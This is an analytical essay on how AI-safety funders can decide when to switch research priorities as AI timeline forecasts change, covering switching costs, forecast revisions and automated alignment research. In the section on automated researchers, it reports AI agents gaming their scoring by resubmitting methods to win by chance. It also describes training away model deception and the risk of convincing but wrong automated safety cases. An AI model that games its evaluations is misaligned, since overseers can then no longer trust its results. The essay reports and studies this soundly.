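New evidence should change a research priority only if it shows that another choice is better by more than the cost of switching. Many striking results about AI don't meet this test. Some leave the current project as the best choice, and others make an alternative look only slightly better, which doesn't justify closing one programme and opening another. Forecasts also reverse, sometimes within months, so a funder that acts on every revision can pay for two switches and end up back with its original project.

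### When switching pays

In the earlier example with two futures, a foundation chose between safeguards for present systems (A), foundational theory (B) and evaluation capacity (C). If short timelines have probability p, A is worth 3 + 7p, B is worth 10 − 9p and C is worth 7. If p starts at 45%, A is worth 6.15 and B is worth 5.95, so the foundation funds C.

The foundation then sees a result that is three times as likely if timelines are short as if they are long. The odds of short timelines were 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. Multiplying them by three gives 2.45, which is a probability of 71%. A is now worth 7.97 and leads C by 0.97. The foundation should switch only if it would lose less than that by switching, counting the abandoned work, the hiring of a new team and the months when neither team produces much.

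If equally strong evidence later points the other way, the probability returns to 45% and C leads A by 0.85. If each switch costs 0.5, both switches look worthwhile at the time, but the foundation has spent 1.0 to return to C. It gets nothing for that money if A produced nothing before the second result arrived.

A switching cost therefore creates two thresholds for p instead of one. If a switch costs s, the foundation should leave C for A when 7p − 4 exceeds s, and return to C when 4 − 7p exceeds s.

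| Cost of each switch | Leave C for A when p is above | Return to C when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 50% |
| 1 | 71.4% | 43% |

When p is between the limits, the foundation should keep its current programme. At a switching cost of 1, even evidence that raises p from 45% to 71% is not quite enough to justify a change. Two foundations with the same beliefs can therefore sensibly fund different programmes if they started with different ones.

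The sums assume that no work has been done yet. Money already spent on C shouldn't affect the choice, but the amount of work left should. If C is 80% finished, the foundation can get all of C's results for the last fifth of the cost, so finishing C may be right even if the foundation wouldn't start it today.

### What it is worth to find out more

A funder can also work out in advance what a piece of evidence would be worth. Imagine a test of AI abilities that comes out positive 75% of the time if timelines are short and 25% of the time if they are long. Starting from 45%, a positive result raises p to 71% and makes A the best choice, worth 7.97. A negative result lowers p to 21% and makes B the best choice, worth 8.07. The chance of a positive result is 47.5%, so the expected payoff of choosing after the test is

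0.475 × 7.97 + 0.525 × 8.07 = 8.02

Without the test, the foundation would fund C and get 7, so knowing the result before committing is worth about 1.02. If the foundation is already running C and loses 0.5 with each switch, the test is worth about 0.52. If it would lose more than 1.07 by switching, the test is worth nothing, because no result would justify a change.

A weaker test can be worthless even when switching is free. If the chances of a positive result are 60% and 40%, p becomes 55% or 35%, and C is best in both cases. But two positive results from independent tests of this strength would raise p to 65%, which is enough to favour A. A foundation shouldn't pay for such a test unless it expects to combine it with others.

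More data does not always make a forecast more precise. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the uncertainty about automated coding, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily widen. If the milestone starts to look further away, the remaining probability spreads over more years. A funder who postpones a decision until forecasters are more certain could wait a year and find them less certain.

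### How one forecaster's dates moved

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts show how quickly a respected estimate can reverse. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His later updates put more emphasis on two other milestones, the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher. The second is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

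| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | Unchanged since late 2022 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | An argument that AI would still have gaps to close after mastering benchmarks |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | None listed |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | None listed |
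| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 | New time-horizon data and an impressive new model |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | New forecasting methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, previously about the end of 2028 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

The two-and-a-half-year difference between the January and April 2026 rows is misleading because the rows describe different milestones. The Automated Coder date moved by about 18 months. Newspapers made a similar mismatched comparison in early 2026, when they compared the group's newer medians with 2027, the year *AI 2027* had treated as the single most likely. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

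*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives four main reasons for the April change. Three concern METR's time horizons: METR had revised its tasks, three new models had results, and Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. The fourth was a judgement by Kokotajlo, who was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that alone brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the total change.

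A foundation that had already accounted for METR's new measurements should have reacted much less to the April forecast, since the forecast was based mostly on those measurements. The foundation could still have learned something from Kokotajlo's opinion of Opus 4.6, though one person's impression of a model deserves less weight than a new set of measurements.

The August change is harder to trace to any one result. Lifland and colleagues added methods based on coding uplift and revenue, and Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. From August, all the group's dates also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some members had assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, while the group's published notes implied that they had allowed for a deliberate slowdown.

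The November change had a much clearer cause. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of at least that much acceleration by November. thezvi, who had already expected a large acceleration, made only minor changes after the same report. People who had assigned different probabilities to METR's result beforehand were right to react differently.

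The source of the November evidence was fairly independent. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. But a result so unlikely under a forecasting model is also a sign that the model is wrong, and Lifland and colleagues could not settle on an explanation. When they kept only the model's runs that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that there might be errors. A funder has good reason to hold a review within days of such a result, but little reason to close a programme that week.

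Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 within a year, then became about 18 months earlier in April. By November, the group put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, close to his original estimate. A foundation that cut urgent work during 2025 and rebuilt it in 2026 would have paid for both changes.

The November range also shows that a dramatic forecast revision may do little to settle research priorities. If the foundation defines short timelines as AGI before 2028, everyone in the group who puts the probability of that below 57% should still favour evaluation capacity. At 65%, A leads by 0.55, only slightly more than the switching cost of 0.5. These figures assume no deliberate slowdown. If the foundation sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay AGI past 2027, the 65% falls to 52%, and C is best again.

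The direction of a forecaster's last revision is a poor guide to the direction of the next. Kokotajlo's published dates moved later four times and then earlier three times. If he could have predicted the next change, he should have made it at once. A run of changes in one direction may mean that a forecaster is reacting too slowly, but a funder who extrapolated Kokotajlo's revisions at the start of 2026 would have been badly wrong.

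### When AI can do some of the research

Evidence can also change the payoffs in the table by showing that a programme needs fewer people than before or a different kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's 50% time horizon now seems to be about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The writer had expected a ratio of about four. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the horizon looks two or three times shorter than on METR's, a much smaller gap than Naam's. A funder should therefore ask how easy each project's results are to check.

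In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on the part of safety research where results can be checked. Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, leaking private information and giving in to users' false beliefs. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and mostly preserved the models' other abilities.

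For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

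The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test their ideas and improve them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. But the difference in cost is large. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $130 in model fees, not counting the chips used for training, while one researcher's eight hours cost up to $1,200.

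Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose or build the tests, agents should search for methods, and people should refine the most promising ones. Their other experiments support part of this division. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. The choice of tests mattered much more, since agents that used a single test found methods that didn't carry over to others. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, so someone also has to check the scoring.

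AI is much less useful where no test exists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Guessing would give 50%, and each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

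The 77% overstates human performance too, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in score. Researchers agreed only about 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Discussing them and dropping judgements they weren't confident about raised this to 68%. A funder could copy that procedure in its own review panels at little cost.

Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues give a stronger reason to keep people on research that is hard to check. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that AI-run alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. People could miss the mistakes because they have no reliable way to judge the work. Based on three case studies of automated research at Arcadia Impact, *Automated alignment runs are hard to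 study* recommends building tools for inspecting such runs and deciding whether their output is useful.

Skilled researchers are scarce, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that there are far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. If agents can improve a model's score on a known failure, researchers should spend more of their time finding failures that nobody has a test for, building tests for them and judging which results to trust. Similarly, research that relies on models' visible reasoning loses value as that reasoning becomes less informative.

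For the foundation, this evidence could cancel the effect of shorter timelines. Much of programme A is fixing known failures in present systems. If AI companies would use agents to do half of that work anyway, the foundation's money adds only half as much, and A's payoffs fall from 10 and 3 to 5 and 1.5. C, at 7, would then beat A even if short timelines were certain. If nobody else will run the agents, the evidence strengthens the case for A, because the foundation could run them itself and get far more safeguards for its money. The foundation needs to find out what the companies plan before it decides.

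The case for reassigning people is still limited to well-understood failures. Most of the experiments used models far smaller than the best ones. In an early test on a stronger system, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on that data, the unfinished model scored 65% on a safety audit, while the released model, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

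### Recording why an agenda changed

A funder who writes down the reason for each change can later tell whether it was a good one. The AI Futures Project's move from time horizons to coding uplift is a useful example. The group explained its reasons and kept running the old method beside the new ones, with less weight, so it could show how much of the shift in a forecast date came from the change of method. It also admitted that its members might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Eli Lifland had seen the results of a simplified model before setting his inputs.

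Without such notes, a forecaster can forget why a forecast changed. Lifland's median for AGI moved from about 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, and he later wrote that he had forgotten exactly why. He also couldn't fully recall why it moved to 2035 a few months later, but thought it was partly because he had spent time around people who expected AGI sooner. The two changes total about 15 years, and he can't check whether his reasons for them still hold.

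A research funder can keep the same kind of record, but keeping an old programme running usually costs more than keeping an old spreadsheet. Before closing a programme, the funder could at least write down what evidence would make it reopen the work, and which people and data it would need.

### Ways to adapt, and what they cost

Staged grants let a funder stop early. In one call for work on measuring AI abilities, Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for a short expression of interest, and expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million lasting six months to two years. But people want more pay, or stay away, when their jobs are insecure.

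Suppose the eight-year training project costs $1 million a year. The foundation could promise all $8 million, or promise two years and then decide on the other six. If the shorter promise raises costs by 10%, a project that runs to the end costs $8.8 million, and one that stops after two years costs $2.2 million. Staging saves money on average if the chance of stopping is above about 12%. At 30%, the expected cost is $6.8 million. The calculation leaves out the effect on researchers, who may choose work that will look good at the two-year review over the slow work the foundation wanted.

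A reserve avoids the cost of switching, because the foundation hasn't yet hired anyone with the money, but it delays the research. In the earlier example, each unit of money spent after the stronger test brings an expected 8.02 instead of 7, so waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the value of the research by less than about 13%. A result due next month might be worth waiting for. A year's wait probably wouldn't be worthwhile if AGI might be three years away, since the research would lose a third of the time available.

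Reviews take staff time and encourage people to change something at every meeting. But if a foundation reviews its plans once a year, new evidence goes unconsidered for six months on average, compared with about six weeks for quarterly reviews. A foundation that held its yearly review in January 2026 would have used Kokotajlo's AGI date of December 2030, just before he began moving his dates earlier, and would have missed the next three revisions before it met again. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to update its forecasts every quarter, which seems a reasonable interval for funders too. Quarterly reviews need not lead funders to switch priorities often, as long as they keep the limits that allow for the cost of switching.

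Triggers fixed in advance cover only what someone thought to include, so the foundation should also let any board member call an extra review when a result seems very surprising.

The evidence behind a trigger should also suit the decision. Sarma and colleagues would base safety and security measures on new AI abilities and on whether these change the risk, for example by helping hackers more than defenders. They think programmes for workers can respond to observed job losses and changes in productivity, and that investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about timelines. On that advice, a shift in Kokotajlo's dates is not enough reason to start or stop a workforce project.

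The biggest loss from changing priorities is often expertise. If a foundation pauses a team for a year, its members will find other jobs. Suppose the rebuilt team needs two years to regain its old speed and works at half speed on average until then. The foundation saves one year's budget but loses two years' work, one during the pause and one during the recovery. Paying a few senior people to stay through the pause would reduce the saving but could preserve much of what the team knows.

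Funding terms should therefore depend on how hard a project is to rebuild. Six-month grants suit work in which AI agents search for fixes to known failures, because the code and results remain when the funding ends. The training group's knowledge is mostly in its members' heads, so the foundation should promise the group a year's notice before any cut and require much stronger evidence before giving that notice.

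## How far ahead can AI research be planned?

Funders can plan AI research in detail for only a year or two, though they can choose some of its directions much further ahead. In other fields, forecasts for 10 to 30 years ahead have often been right about slow changes or about what would eventually be possible, but much less reliable about dates. Based on published forecasts, a five-year programme has a 4% to 41% chance of finishing before the Automated Coder arrives. A funder can still start long projects if it decides beforehand what would make it change course and can act quickly enough when that happens.

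### Political forecasts over 25 years

While scoring experts' shorter-range predictions, Philip Tetlock also collected some for 25 years ahead. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers after the last ones came due in 2022. Its Brier scores use a scale half as large as the IARPA tournament's, so always answering 50% earns a score of 0.25.

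| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear weapons, 5 years | Nuclear weapons, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the topic | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Always predict no change | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Always give the true average rate of change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear experts easily beat both rules, even though the second rule uses a rate that nobody could have known in advance. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't. Experts on borders did no better than other forecasters.

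Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the nuclear result rests on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues also chose topics on which little was likely to change, and they admit that the questions were easy and the period calm. Some things that matter to AI research may change as slowly, such as which countries can make advanced chips. But AI's abilities can double in months, and the 25-year record gives little reason to trust long-range forecasts of them.

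The study also found that people who saw a real risk within five years usually didn't raise their estimate enough for longer periods, a mistake funders could easily make. If an event has the same chance f each year, its chance of happening within T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A foundation that sees a 10% chance of a paradigm change each year should therefore put the chance of at least one at 41% during a five-year project and 57% during an eight-year one.

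### Forecasts of technology

Technology forecasts have a mixed record, partly because researchers score them differently. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

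In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, who had worked on that study, checked 435 forecasts for at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. The success rates were 34% at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 36% beyond 20 years. The rate does not fall with distance, mostly because the 30% rule allows larger errors in longer forecasts. A 30-year forecast succeeds if it is within nine years of the right date, which is longer than the foundation's whole training project.

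Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, those from scenarios and games 30%, and those from expert opinion 16%. These rates are weak evidence about the methods themselves, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study and half the successful trend forecasts came from one NASA report. Without the NASA report, the success rate for trends drops below 40%. A more useful finding from Fye and colleagues is that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

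The most favourable result comes from Kott and Perconti's (2018) *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score each from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A forecast counted as true if any country had a tested, working system, whether or not its army used it. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communication averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

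Those scores probably overstate how accurate the forecasts were. Kott and Perconti removed qualifications such as "if research succeeds", had no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, and didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had missed. The scientists also judged the forecasts about two years before 2020. A result more relevant to research funding is that at least 72 of the 81 forecasts pointed to areas where research had advanced significantly and was still going on. This is a weak test, since a field can attract money for decades without producing anything useful, but it suggests that people can choose a direction for research without knowing when it will yield useful results.

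Forecasts about information technology also did best in an older set. In 1967, Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist who pioneered scenarios, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communication. Albright attributes the difference to steady improvements in cost and performance that were already visible in 1967. AI has such trends too, but they cover only a few years, and errors in trend forecasts grow quickly the further ahead the forecasts reach.

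*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) is the most relevant review for a funder, because Muehlhauser wrote it to help Open Philanthropy decide how far to rely on long-range forecasts in its grantmaking. He concluded that past forecasting exercises teach very little. Many forecasts were too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and seldom had much incentive to be accurate. He also doubted that the random guesses Fye and Mullins used for comparison were a good baseline, and without one, a success rate of 35% could reflect either skill or easy questions.

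### Trends against experts in energy

Energy costs allow a fairer comparison between trend models and experts, because both can forecast the same number. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) used data from past years to forecast the costs of six energy technologies, then compared the forecasts with costs in 2019. In one group of models, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Another group uses Wright's law, which says that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

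CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* compared forecasts by experts and models for six technologies, looking at most ten years ahead. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer for five of the six technologies. Yet both methods underestimated progress in almost every case. On AI benchmarks, too, forecasts from recent trends have usually been more accurate than judgement but have sometimes been too cautious. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) also note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts are often seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes falling outside their ranges.

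Experts can still help if forecasters ask about things they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. Forecasters then use the costs of similar technologies to turn these ratings into a range. When researchers tested this method on solar and wind power, 83–100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs. A foundation could similarly ask AI researchers which parts of a project a program can check, rather than when AI will be able to do the whole project.

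### Lead times for AI research

The lead time of a research project runs from the decision to fund it until someone can use the result. Kott and Perconti report that a major American defence system often takes about 20 years to go from concept to first use, and that the underlying science can take another ten. AI safety research is much quicker, but its lead time is longer than the research itself. A five-year programme that needs nine months to hire people and a year to get its methods adopted has a lead time of almost seven years.

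Even if the staff are ready to start in December 2026, a five-year programme won't end until December 2031. In the August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder is January 2030, 23 months before the programme ends. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that it will arrive by April 2030, 20 months before the programme ends.

The table gives the approximate chance that the Automated Coder arrives before a programme of each length finishes. The figures come from smooth curves through each forecaster's three published dates.

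| Programme starting December 2026 | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| 2 years | 77% | 49% | 36% |
| 5 years | 96% | 67% | 59% |
| 8 years | 99% | 76% | 67% |

On Lifland's forecast, extending a programme from one year to five adds 39 percentage points to the risk that it finishes after the Automated Coder arrives, while extending it from five years to eight adds only eight more. If the Automated Coder hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, there is about an 80% chance that it won't arrive in the next three years. A foundation that shares Lifland's view and accepts the risk of a five-year project should therefore not reject an eight-year one just because it is longer.

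These forecasts assume that companies move as fast as technically possible. If there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that delays the Automated Coder past 2031, Lifland's 59% falls to 44%, and the five-year programme will probably finish first. However, the forecasters have become more concerned about fast progress since August because of METR's findings at Anthropic.

### Should funders still start long programmes?

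A programme that is still running when the Automated Coder arrives may be too late to affect how companies build the systems that follow, though this isn't a deadline for every project. AI might also do the remaining work much faster. Suppose AI triples the speed of the research from January 2030, when the programme has done 37 of its 60 months of work. The other 23 months of work then take about eight months, so the programme finishes around September 2030. A team that starts in January 2030 and does all 60 months of work at the faster pace finishes around September 2031, so three years of early work bring the result forward by only about a year. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the gain is less than four months.

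That can still be worthwhile, since a few months could matter a great deal if companies are about to release a dangerous system. The argument for waiting also applies only to work that AI can speed up. A study that tracks AI's effects on workers for five years takes five years however capable AI becomes. AI may not speed up earning regulators' trust either.

Early results can also make AI agents more useful as researchers later, since Anthropic's automated safety researchers depended heavily on good tests. A five-year programme could therefore spend its first two years building tests, collecting examples of dangerous behaviour and recording which methods failed. AI agents could use this work in 2029, even if the programme's own research was unfinished.

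Training people is the strongest reason to plan far ahead. A student who begins a doctorate in 2027 will usually finish in the early 2030s, and will then need more time to learn to run a team. Lifland gives a 10% chance that the Automated Coder will arrive after October 2070, and in that case these people would have decades to work. The foundation can therefore reasonably promise people several years of support, provided their projects produce something usable each year.

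### How forecasts change what they predict

Forecasts of AI are also hard to use because people act on them, which affects the outcome. This effect is called *reflexivity*. It is part of the reason Moore's law lasted, since a chip maker that expected its rivals to double the density of their chips by a certain date had to aim for the same date. Because the industry was partly meeting its own schedule, the law's long record is weaker evidence that a trend will last when nobody is trying to maintain it.

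Vanston, chairman of the forecasting consultancy Technology Futures, argues that the best forecasts often never come true because decision-makers act to prevent the predicted outcome. If a forecast of an AI disaster leads companies to add safeguards and no disaster follows, the forecast may have been valuable even though it was wrong.

There is less evidence that AI timelines have this effect. Sarma and colleagues write that models based on computing power increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI. Scott Alexander also based his advice to fund verification technology on a scenario with a deadline. Anthropic's huge spending commitments imply that it expects enormous growth, but that expectation may come from its own sales and research rather than published timelines. No one seems to have measured how much a forecast of AGI has changed investment, researchers' careers or government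 policy.

In an extreme case, reflexivity can make it impossible to publish a correct date. Suppose that a forecast of less than four years frightens governments into slowing AI development, so AGI takes six years. If the forecast is four years or more, governments don't act, and AGI takes three. Any date a forecaster publishes will then be wrong. The forecaster can avoid this problem by saying that AGI will take three years if governments don't intervene. The condition in the AI Futures Project's forecasts works the same way, but funders then have to estimate the chance of a slowdown themselves.

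### Planning a sequence of options

Water planners face the same difficulty, because governments respond to floods and droughts in ways that change later risks. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, include these responses in the uncertainty a plan has to handle. In their approach, planners work out when each option would stop meeting its goal and which options would still be available then, instead of choosing one policy for the whole period. The researchers call the point at which an option stops meeting its goal a tipping point, and its estimated timing a sell-by date.

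Planners draw their options as a map that resembles a metro plan, with transfer stations where they can switch from one action to another. In one example, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would then work for the rest of the century, as would C in all but one scenario. Action B would work for only about five years before planners had to switch again. Planners compare the costs and side effects of each route, start the actions needed now, and use signposts and triggers to decide when to switch.

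Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on a plan for the Rhine delta. They acknowledge that short-term results cannot prove that a planning method works, so this one's value for AI research is also uncertain. But it requires a funder to prepare the next option before the current one fails. The table sketches a pathway for an AI evaluation programme, with illustrative triggers.

| Option | Trigger for moving on | What to prepare beforehand |
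|---|---|---|
| Tasks that a program scores | The best model passes 70% of the longest tasks | Longer tasks and experts to grade them |
| Longer tasks that experts grade | Models master a set faster than people can build the next | Access to real projects inside AI companies |
| Real projects that experts grade | Experts disagree about more than a third of the results | AI graders, tested on work with known faults |
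| AI grades the work and people check samples | AI misses more than one in ten faults that people planted | Restrictions that don't depend on test results |
| Restrictions on what models can access | Researchers develop a test that works again | A way to check the new test |

If companies refuse access, the foundation would have to go directly from longer tasks to AI graders. If progress stalls, it can stay with the first option for years and avoid the cost of switching. In either case, the foundation should begin negotiating access now, because negotiations could take longer than building a test.

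### When change is faster than the review cycle

In a typical case that Haasnoot and colleagues describe, a tipping point is about 50 years away, and planners can be wrong by ten years without much harm. A yearly review is easily frequent enough. An AI test can become obsolete within a year, so the foundation has to set its trigger well below the test's limit:

trigger = limit × 2^(−delay / doubling time)

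The delay is the longest wait for a review plus the time needed to prepare the next option. Suppose a new set of tasks can measure time horizons of up to 200 hours and its replacement takes nine months to build. The table shows the time horizon at which the foundation must order the replacement.

| Review cycle | Longest delay | Horizons double every 7 months | Horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
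| Quarterly | 12 months | 61 hours | 20 hours |
| Yearly | 21 months | 25 hours | 3.5 hours |

With yearly reviews and the faster growth, the trigger is 3.5 hours. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, so the foundation would need to order the replacement before it started using the new tasks. Quarterly reviews would help, as would letting the programme's director spend money already set aside for the next option without waiting for the board. The foundation could also skip an option that would last only a few months.

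None of this helps if AI improves fast enough. If horizons doubled every month, they would grow 512-fold in the nine months it takes to build the new tasks. Even if the director could order the tasks immediately, she would have to do so when horizons reached about 23 minutes to have them ready by the 200-hour limit. The foundation would then have to stop replacing tests and work on restrictions that would still protect people when nobody could measure what a model can do.
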